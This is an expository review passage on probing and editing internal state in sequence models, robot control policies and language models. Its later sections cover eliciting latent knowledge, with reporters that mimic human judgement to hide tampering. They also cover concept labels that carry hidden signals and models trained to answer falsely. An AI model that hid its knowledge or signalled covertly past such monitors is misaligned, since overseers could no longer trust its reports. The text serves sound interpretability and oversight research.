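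They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. They then drew a second map from correct directions with random mistakes added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the network's errors.

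The probe could usually identify the taxi's intersection, but the network's later directions also depended on the route the taxi had taken to get there. An operator who corrected the intersection in the activations might therefore fail to make the network behave as though the taxi were there, though Vafa and colleagues did not try such an edit.

The same tests gave opposite results for the two versions of Othello-GPT. The tournament version scored 0 per cent on compression, and the random-game version scored 98 per cent. Replacing 1 per cent of moves with other legal moves reduced the tournament version's share of valid games from 100 to 66 per cent, while the random-game version still completed 99 per cent. Nanda and colleagues had edited the random-game version, which passed. Training on random games probably helped because they cover many positions that experts would avoid, but this version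 was also trained on far more games.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on a small seating puzzle. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. That result is more than two years old and is weak evidence about current models.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

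In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use the underlying state when they learn something new. With their inductive bias probe, they trained a network further on a few examples and examined how it generalised. For Othello, they randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained the network on some of the labels, and tested its predictions for the rest. A network that generalises from the board should give the same answer for any two move lists that lead to the same position, and should be free to give different answers for different positions.

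On both measures, 1 is a perfect score. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. The same kind of transformer without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843. The training had not made the network more consistent about identical boards, and it had made the network more likely to confuse different ones.

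Networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the full board, many of the output boards were wrong but had exactly the right set of legal moves.

This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' 99.6 per cent accuracy because the two experiments test different things. A linear probe reads a network whose weights stay fixed, whereas further training changes the weights and may lead the network to rely on whatever features are easiest to use. An operator's edit to the represented board could therefore change the next move as intended but have little effect on a task the network learns later.

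In the paper's best-known experiment, a transformer learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searched for formulas to describe them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

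Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the set-up made the law very hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Since the tokens started with random vectors, the network initially had no information about which bins were neighbours. In the trained network, a linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without accurate distances can't learn a force that depends on distance.

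Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers, which preserved distances. They added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors would not build up as it predicted further ahead. Finally, they limited how many past positions it could use, because in Newtonian mechanics the current and previous positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time step is short. They report that with this limit, the network developed an internal representation of the forces.

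The reply makes a good case that transformers can learn Newton's law from orbits, but it also confirms that a network can predict accurately without learning the law. Someone who already knows the physics can easily choose the third change, but with an unfamiliar machine, nobody could be sure how much of the past the network should be given.

When given a long history, Liu and colleagues' network predicted as Kepler had, by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it. An ellipse describes an orbit well, but an operator who probed this network for gravitational force might find very little and wrongly conclude that it had only memorised paths. The linear probes for black and white had failed on Othello-GPT for much the same reason.

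## World state in learned control policies

The networks in the previous section learned to predict sequences, so they had to track anything that affected the next item. A control policy learns to act, and it can often succeed while tracking much less. A robot trained to put a bowl on a plate has to locate the bowl, but it may never need to remember whether a nearby drawer was open. Once the drawer is out of the camera's view, the network may contain no information about it for a probe to read.

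### What recurrent networks keep

Policies for partly observed worlds often use a recurrent network, which updates a vector called the hidden state after each action and observation. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how much information the hidden state contains about the correct belief state. Their networks learned to estimate the total future reward for each possible action, and the policy chose the action with the highest estimate.

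One of their test worlds was a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees which way the treasure lies, then walks down a corridor of length 50 and has to turn the right way at the end. Lambrechts and colleagues knew the rules of the maze, so they could calculate the correct belief *b* at every step and compare it with the hidden state *h*. They used mutual information, which is

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

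Here *p(h, b)* is the probability that hidden state *h* and belief *b* occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. The result is zero if the hidden state contains no information about the belief. The maximum in this maze is log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, because an agent following the best policy is equally likely to be in any of 102 states.

The best networks reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Reward and mutual information rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. In four other tests, including a mountain walk in which the agent could sense only its approximate altitude, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60. Nobody had trained these networks to represent beliefs, but those that represented them more fully usually earned more reward.

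Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them along with its usual observations. As training went on, the hidden state contained more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy, so further training can reduce what an operator can learn about the irrelevant variables from the hidden state, even when behaviour no longer improves.

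The loss was gradual. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze itself, because there was much more to know about them. But mutual information measures only what a decoder could extract in principle, and an operator would have to build that decoder. The mutual information also fell when the agent took more random actions. A readout may therefore be weakest when a robot has strayed from its usual course, which is probably when an operator most wants it.

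Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that learned only to predict what a randomly moving agent would see. They built two versions of a small simulated room containing two objects. The objects did nothing in one version, while in the other, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, which abruptly changed its view. They then trained a separate readout on the frozen network to locate the objects.

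When touching the objects had consequences, the network retained their locations after the agent had turned away; otherwise, the readout could locate them only while they were in view. With the method that benefited most, adding consequences reduced the readout's loss from 0.164 to 0.086. The network could also use negative evidence. After the agent had seen one object, the readout narrowed its estimate for the other, excluding some places where the agent had already looked.

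Livingstone kept a mode for every component in its model, including those that the current plan didn't use. A learned policy isn't guaranteed to keep track of objects that don't affect its task. If an operator may one day need to know whether a drawer is open, the designers should train the policy so that its performance depends on knowing this.

They should also check that the readout isn't supplying the answer itself. In another room that Guo and colleagues used, the objects were in the same places in every episode. The readout located them accurately, but Guo and colleagues think it had memorised the places. A display based on this readout would keep showing the objects in their usual positions after somebody moved them.

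### Training a policy to keep more

Training the hidden state on predictions as well as rewards can make it retain more information. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) adds a second network that starts from the agent's hidden state and predicts what the agent will see several steps later. The next frame usually looks much like the last few, so predicting it takes little memory. Predicting a more distant frame may require remembering a building that is currently behind the agent.

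One test of the hidden state used a simulated city of coloured boxes, where a scripted program chose the agent's movements and there was no reward. A separate decoder drew a map of the city from the hidden state. New buildings appeared on the map as they came into view and stayed there after the agent had passed them.

What the decoder could recover depended on the kind of prediction the network learned to make. Networks that learned to pick out the true future view from alternatives gave the best estimates of the agent's position but poor maps, while those that learned to generate the future view gave the best maps. Designers would therefore need some idea in advance of what operators will want to decode.

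Storing more information does not always make a city's layout easier to recover. The decoder drew better maps from a memory that compressed its contents than from one that kept every past vector, even though the latter probably contained the layout. In Gregor and colleagues' tests with rewards, the extra predictions reduced the agent's running speed by roughly 20 to 40 per cent, but the agent also needed less experience to learn its tasks. The slowdown seems reasonable in exchange for a fuller record of the world.

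### Reading symbols from a robot model

Much recent work on robots uses vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. One of these, OpenVLA, has about 7 billion parameters and combines an image encoder with the language model Llama 2. At each step it outputs seven numbers, which change the position and rotation of the robot's hand and open or close its gripper. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to turn OpenVLA's activations into a list of facts much like Livingstone's.

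The experiment used ten simulated tasks in which a robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. The instruction specifies which of two bowls to take, for example "the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin". Lu and colleagues defined 236 statements that could be true or false at any moment:

| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Object state | 224 | The bowl is on the plate; the bowl is left of the ramekin; the drawer is open |
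| Action state | 12 | The robot has grasped the bowl; it should move towards the plate |

The simulator provides the position of every object, so the team wrote detector functions to label each statement automatically. They ran OpenVLA until it had completed each task five times, recording its activations and the correct labels at every step. They split the data by whole episode into training and test sets, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a probe could otherwise score well by memorising them.

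OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers, plus an initial layer that converts the inputs into vectors, so there were 33 sets of activations. Lu and colleagues trained two linear probes on the 4,096 activations in each set, one for object states and one for action states. The linear probe in the first section divided the probability among competing answers, but these probes gave each statement its own probability of being true. They therefore didn't need a category for each of the 2²²⁴ possible combinations of true and false among 224 statements.

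Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers but markedly lower in layer 0, the first. Lu and colleagues had expected object states to be easiest to read in the early layers and action states in the later ones, reasoning that the model processes the scene before selecting an action. The results did not show this pattern.

The score of 0.90 is hard to judge because the paper gives neither a baseline for always choosing the more common answer nor a control task of the kind described in the first section. Lu and colleagues removed statements that were true in less than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of the training frames, but if a statement is true in 5 per cent of frames, a probe that always answers "false" still scores 0.95. They also acknowledge that the tasks were too similar. Only the two black bowls changed places between tasks, and the robot always had to put one of them on the same plate,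 so a probe could infer many of the starting positions just by recognising the task.

Removing the rare statements also means the probes can't report some events that matter. The team dropped "the stove is turned on" because the stove in the scene was never on. This makes sense when measuring accuracy, but an operator would want to know if the stove came on. A probe needs examples of a state to learn to detect it, whereas Livingstone's engineers could write a mode for a failure that had never happened.

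All the training episodes were also successful. In a successful episode, the label "should move towards the plate" describes both the correct next step and what the robot is about to do. The detectors labelled the correct step, so in a failed episode the probe might output that step while the arm was moving somewhere else.

### A live monitor

Lu and colleagues connected their probes to DIARC, a program that reasons with explicit symbols and keeps a store of beliefs. A user chooses a task in DIARC, which passes the instruction to OpenVLA. At every step, the probes read two of OpenVLA's layers, the best one for objects and the best one for actions, and DIARC adds the results to its store as facts such as "grasped(bowl_1)".

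The operator sees the camera picture, refreshed 5 to 10 times a second, beside a list of these facts. A fact turns green when it becomes true and red when it becomes false. After the task, the operator can use a slider to step back through the pictures and facts. DIARC can also check for contradictions, such as a bowl listed as both on the plate and inside the drawer. This is useful because the probe classifies each statement separately and can mark both as true.

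The display is easy to read, but DIARC's store is only a copy, so an operator who deleted "grasped(bowl_1)" from it would not change OpenVLA's next movement. On Deep Space 1, by contrast, an operator's message changed the estimate that the flight software used. Lu and colleagues suggest that DIARC might one day intervene when it detects a contradiction, but in this experiment it only monitored OpenVLA.

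### Information that the robot ignores

A fact may be easy to decode from a robot model yet have little influence on the robot's actions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave five robot models various kinds of instruction, including correct, empty and negated ones. In every model, a linear probe on the late layers identified the kind of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when they told one model, π0.5, not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7 per cent of 30 trials, compared with 86.7 per cent under the normal instruction.

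The models did use the instruction when the same scene allowed several goals. On one set of such tasks, π0.5 succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time with the correct instruction and 5.8 per cent with an empty one. But when the objects on the table made the task obvious, some models hardly needed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 96 per cent of trials on one such set without it. Whether a decoded fact affects behaviour can therefore depend on the situation, so the result of a test in one scene may not hold in another.

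Grant and colleagues also overwrote activations in π0.5 while it was running. Like many of these models, π0.5 has a vision-language part that processes the pictures and instruction, and an "action expert" that generates the movements. The team recorded the action expert's activations during one task, then wrote them into two of its layers at every step while the model was given a different scene and instruction. In simulation, the robot's movements resembled those of the recorded task, rather than the task it had been given, 99.6 per cent of the time. With the same method, the figure was 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5.

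When the experiment was repeated with π0.5 on a real robot arm, the arm performed the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 trials with one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 with the pair reversed. Random edits of the same size produced the recorded task in only 1 of 48 trials, which shows that the original edit controlled the arm.

Replacing the activations didn't work like correcting a belief, though. When Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on empty air. The recorded activations evidently specified a place in the workspace rather than the block itself. Because the experimenters replaced the activations at every step, camera input couldn't correct the error. An operator's message to Livingstone also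 replaced an estimate, but later readings could still contradict it.

### Changing the object or the place

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) tests three robot models, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, by copying selected activations from one run into another. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. If the copied activations make the arm reach for the banana, they may have changed the model's representation of which object to pick up, its representation of where the objects are, or only the position the arm should move to.

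To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenters chose donor runs that differed from the original in different ways. This table gives the predicted effect of copying each kind of information:

| What the copied activations contain | Donor: other object, same target place | Donor: other object, other target place | Donor: same object, other target place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the scene | Reach changes | No change | Reach changes |
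| Requested object | Reach changes | Reach changes | No change |
| Target location | No change | Reach changes | Reach changes |

To score an edit, they treated the arm's path as a list of positions and compared two changes to it. One, *d*, is the change that the edit produces. The other, *r*, is the change that occurs in the original scene when the instruction names the other object. The score is

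$$E = \frac{\langle d, r \rangle}{\langle r, r \rangle}$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. An edit with no effect in the direction of the other object scores 0, and one that moves the path all the way there scores 1.

In the early layers, the activations for the pictures contained the layout, and those for the noun in the instruction contained the requested object. Copying the activations for "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left made the arm reach to its right, where the banana was in the current scene. This is much closer to a real correction than Grant and colleagues' replay, because the model combined the new information with the current scene.

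In later layers, the activations for the text also contained the target's location, which the text didn't mention. The action expert relied mostly on a narrow band of these layers. In MolmoBot, replacing what it received from layer 24 alone moved the path more than halfway to the other object, and replacing three layers around it moved the path nearly 70 per cent of the way. When the donor run had a different object in the same place, the effect at this connection was at most 0.022 in all three models. By that point, the action expert was evidently receiving the location to reach for, not the object's name.

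This was tested by removing connections between the two parts of MolmoBot. A version trained with only 3 of the 36 connections succeeded in 46.7 per cent of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9 per cent for the full model. When the existing model was trained further with only layer 12 connected, which is outside the important band, it averaged 17.8 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent after the same amount of further training with only layer 24 connected.

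An operator therefore has to choose the right layer for an edit as well as the right direction. Changing the noun in a late layer may have little effect, because the model has already used it to compute a location. In π0.5, the location is also present in the image activations, so changing only the text activations may leave another copy in place. The swapping experiments covered only 13 pairs of objects in two positions, at the first moment of each task, and they needed a donor run in which the model already had the desired information. They are good evidence that the information guides the arm's reach, but they don't show that an operator could correct a robot halfway through a task.

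### Steering with a probe

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) edited robot models without a donor run in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They changed the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and of π0 on a real arm. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, this kind of edit altered the robot's speed and how high it lifted things. This gives useful control over how the robot moves, but it doesn't correct the model's beliefs about the scene.

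Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to reading a state and then rewriting it. Grant and colleagues write that it used linear probes to observe features in π0.5 and made the smallest linear edit that would move those features to a chosen value. The edits changed the robot's grasp and which object it chose. *RoboIRS* (2026) also uses the weights of a linear classifier to edit π0.5, along with another model called Cosmos Policy, but it aims to make the predicted actions more like those of successful runs. Such an edit might help a robot without revealing what it had got wrong.

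An edit may also change activations in one part of a model without changing how the arm moves. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes models whose activations don't respond to a changed instruction from models whose activations respond but whose action expert uses only part of the change. It reports a mismatch between the change in activations and their causal effect for direction words in GR00T N1.7. In the second kind of model, a probe reading taken after an edit would look right even if the robot still moved the wrong way.

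There is a further difficulty that language models mostly don't have. A robot's action changes the world, which changes the next camera picture and so the next set of activations. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that existing probes of robot models read the present state, while a decision often depends on what will happen if the robot carries out a planned movement. They propose a probe of the form

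$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \langle \lambda(x), \gamma_\psi(u) \rangle$$

where *x* is the physical state, *u* is a planned sequence of actions, and *F_u(x)* is the state that it would lead to. The quantity *ψ* might be the height of a cup, and *λ(x)* is the vector of activations. The probe's weights, *γ*, depend on the planned actions, so the same activations can give one forecast for lifting the arm and another for lowering it.

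Jeong and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of physical systems, a representation exists that makes this formula arbitrarily accurate. They don't prove that training will produce such a representation, but they report that linear probes and edits were competitive with more flexible methods on OpenVLA-OFT. In their theory, the right direction for an edit generally depends on the current state. For example, raising the hand lifts a cup the robot is holding, but not one still on the table. An operator who always uses the same "higher" direction might therefore find that it works only in some states.

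### Building the readable layer in

Designers can avoid much of this searching by giving the policy a separate estimate of the state and making it act on that estimate. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to update a belief by approximating Bayes' rule, and a policy that takes that belief as input. Training requires the true state, which a simulator or extra laboratory sensors can provide. After training, the system needs only ordinary observations.

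The network learns the states in this belief, and they have no human names. But the method also trains a decoder that converts them back into simulator states, so an operator could in principle translate the belief into familiar terms. Avalos and colleagues designed the system to guarantee that the belief keeps the information the policy needs to earn reward, rather than to allow this translation.

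A concept bottleneck uses human labels from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) for classifying images. One part of the network predicts a set of labelled variables, and the other sees only those variables. For a control policy, this becomes

$$\hat{c} = g(\text{history}), \qquad a = f(\hat{c})$$

where *ĉ* might include "bowl grasped" and "drawer open", and *a* is the action. An operator who overwrites a value in *ĉ* changes the input to *f* directly, and can run *f* on the new value to see what the robot would do.

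Koh and colleagues tested the design on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying species of birds. It was about as accurate as ordinary networks, and its accuracy improved significantly when they corrected its mistakes about concepts, such as whether an X-ray showed bone spurs. These tasks involve one decision per image, but a robot makes many decisions in a row, and *g* produces a new estimate each time. If an operator corrects "bowl grasped" for one step, the same mistake will probably return at the next, so the system has to hold the correction or feed it back into the network's memory. If the system holds the correction for too long, it may become wrong, for example because the bowl has slipped.

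A bottleneck can also expose a bad strategy. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse and colleagues used one to discover that an agent playing Pong was relying on the position of its opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. Because the paddle was a named input, they could remove it and train the agent to use the ball's position instead.

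The main difficulty is getting the labels. Lu and colleagues could label 236 statements at every step because they had a simulator and wrote a detector for each type of statement. On a real robot, people or additional sensors would have to supply the labels. The list of statements also has to contain everything the task requires. "The bowl is left of the plate" helps an operator, but an arm can't find the bowl without its distance and height. If the designers leave something out, the policy will perform worse. They can let unlabelled information bypass the bottleneck to compensate, but the policy may come to depend on the bypass, which would make overwriting the labels less effective.

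Extra information can also leak through the labels. Suppose a network learns to predict "bowl grasped" and to move the arm at the same time. It might output 0.99 when the grip is firm and 0.90 when the bowl is starting to slip, and the policy might learn to squeeze harder at 0.90. An operator would read both values as "grasped". If the operator replaced 0.90 with 1, the policy might not squeeze harder, and the robot might drop the bowl. A yes-or-no fact contains at most one bit of information, but a probability with two decimal places has 101 possible values, enough for more than six bits.

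Rounding every value to 0 or 1 closes this channel. But a network with many labels could still use one that rarely matters, such as "drawer open", to signal something else, though this would cause a few labelling errors. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) reports that learned concepts contained information beyond their labels, and that the natural countermeasures did not fully remove it.

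Engineers can prevent the acting part from learning such a code by training it only on the true values of the labels. It then responds to "grasped" as the operator understands the word, but it has not been trained on the predicting part's mistakes, so it may perform worse when nobody is there to correct them. If the two parts have trained together, engineers can replace all the predicted values with the true ones in a simulator. If the robot then does worse, it was probably using the labels for something other than their stated meaning.

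## Probes for what a language model takes to be true

Engineers who build a robot policy around named labels decide in advance which facts it will act on, but a language model trained on text has no such labels. An operator can ask the model whether a statement is true, but models repeat common misconceptions, tend to agree with mistaken users, and may learn to give answers that merely look right to the people who rate them. Researchers have therefore tried to read the answer from the model's activations. It is easy to train a probe that separates true statements from false ones, but much harder to tell whether the probe has found the model's own estimate of what is true or something else that coincided with truth in the training examples.

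### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the difficulty. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that people can't operate it. A learned predictor takes a camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried them out. People judge whether such videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the vault searches for actions whose predicted video scores well.

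Some of these actions stop a robber. Others might let the robber swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video could look the same. But to predict what the camera would show afterwards, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues call the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Extra cameras would help, but they don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them.

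The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those situations and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would perform perfectly in this training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's estimate into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator uses those variables to pick the matching description. The "human simulator" ignores the predictor's estimate and answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

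When people can tell from the video what happened, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same training error. Their answers differ only when the tampering would fool a person, which is when an operator needs the reporter. If the people who label the training examples sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower training error because it reproduces those mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, held a prize contest, and its *ELK prize results* describes an entry that used pairs of imagined worlds. The diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other, but the camera shows the same thing in both. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out a pure human simulator, though someone would still have to ensure that the reporter was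 responding to the theft rather than to some other difference. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on the problem, or at least understand why it was hard, by the end of 2022. The title of a more recent paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), suggests that not everyone shares their optimism.

Livingstone needed no reporter, because operators read the same entry that the flight software used. If the entry was false, Livingstone itself was mistaken. If a learned reporter gives a false answer, the model may be mistaken, or the reporter may have replaced the model's correct estimate with a human guess. This applies both to reporters that answer in sentences and to linear probes that output one number.

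### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on human labels may learn to imitate people, so one option is to train it without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

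The method starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" (call this *x⁺*) and once by "No" (*x⁻*). The model processes both versions, and the experimenter records the activations *φ(x⁺)* and *φ(x⁻)*. The most conspicuous difference between them is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average over all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No":

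$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

A linear probe then turns each result into a probability of being true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here *θ* is a vector of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. CCS chooses *θ* and *b* to minimize the average, over all the questions, of

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

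The first term penalizes the probe if its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" don't add up to one. By itself, this would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes it unless it confidently rejects one of the answers. These invented values show how the terms work together:

| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
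| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer the question, CCS averages *p(x⁺)* and 1 − *p(x⁻)*, which gives 0.85 in the first row. However, a probe that classifies every true answer as false and every false answer as true would also be consistent and confident. Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations of the probe's output and reported the more accurate one, so the method still needs some labels.

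Across ten sets of questions and five language models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to stop them favouring one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

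The model may have had the right answer and given the wrong one, or the prefix may simply have confused the part of the model that produces the output. Burns and colleagues noticed that correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, which suggests the second explanation. They did not test CCS on a model that was actually lying.

The consistency requirement may also have contributed less than it appears to. When Burns and colleagues dropped it and used the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differed most, accuracy was still 70.1 per cent.

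### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels, but an even simpler calculation. They argue that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of a statement linearly. If so, a flat boundary separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones, and the direction at right angles to the boundary is the "truth direction", as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains. The mass-mean probe estimates this direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

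$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(a) = w^\top a$$

Suppose a network had just two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 0) for false ones. The direction *w* is the difference between these averages, (2, 1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 0.2) scores 5.2, while the point halfway between the averages scores 4.5, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

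Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, adjusts its weights to separate the training statements as well as it can, so it may put a large weight on a small difference found only in those statements. The mass-mean probe can't do this, because it makes no adjustments after taking the averages. It tends to be less accurate on statements like those in the training set, but it is often more accurate on new kinds.

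Its direction is also a good choice for editing. Belrose proved in 2023 that moving the activations along this direction raises the score of every linear probe that usefully separates the two classes, so the edit should have some effect whichever of those probes' directions the network uses.

The strongest evidence for a shared truth direction is that a probe trained on one subject can work on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's results with those of a classifier that uses only the words of each statement. When trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller and tested on Spanish-to-English translations, this classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The mass-mean probes were right 97 per cent of the time on both the 13-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Statements about numbers and statements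 about Spanish vocabulary seem to have little in common apart from being true or false.

But when the probe was trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, it was right just 7 per cent of the time on the smaller model. A score that low means the errors were systematic. The probe had probably learned to detect when the first number was larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The probe on the larger model scored 55 per cent, so it hadn't learned to detect truth either.

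### Models trained to answer falsely

To test whether probes can recover the truth from a model that doesn't output it, researchers need a model whose false answers they can predict. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by training eight open models separately on 12 sets of questions. A quirky model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but makes a particular mistake if the name is "Bob". For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", a model trained on sums accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another just checks for words such as "not" and "never".

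Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer is always the same as the answer the model is about to give. A probe may therefore learn to read either one. The vault poses much the same problem, but here the experimenters can switch to prompts with Bob, where the two answers can differ, and find out which one the probe has learned.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe 1, and a probe that always has them the wrong way round 0. The share of the gap recovered is

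$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap. It uses the same pairs of activations as CCS, but with labels. In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

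| Method in the harder test | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Mass-mean on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Mass-mean | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all the questions | 15% |

To make some of Bob's mistakes, a model must first work out the truth. It can't check that a sum is wrong in the first digit without computing the right sum, so it is no surprise that a probe can find the right answer. But a model can look for the word "not" without judging what a sentence implies, and the best probe still recovered 86 per cent of the gap on those questions. Training the models to answer falsely evidently left most of the information about the right answers in place.

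Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over chance is at least 95 per cent of the best layer's. An operator can identify this layer from Alice's prompts alone, without any known examples of the model lying.

When a model's answers are correct, an operator can't distinguish a signal that follows the answer from one that follows the truth. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how strongly a small model, Qwen3-4B, favoured "yes" over "no" as it wrote out its reasoning. On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 words or word pieces before the answer appeared, and linear readouts recovered it very accurately. In one arithmetic task the model was right 84 per cent of the time,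 but its settled preference always matched the answer it gave, even when that answer was wrong.

A probe can also be more accurate than the model's output because the output discards information. If a model must choose between two words, its choice depends on a single number computed from the final activations, and anything that doesn't affect this number is lost. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an extreme case. A model answered "yes" in all 1,703 trials, including 503 where this was certainly wrong, so its answers carried no information. Probes on its activations still distinguished valid from invalid cases far better than would be possible from the wording of the questions alone.

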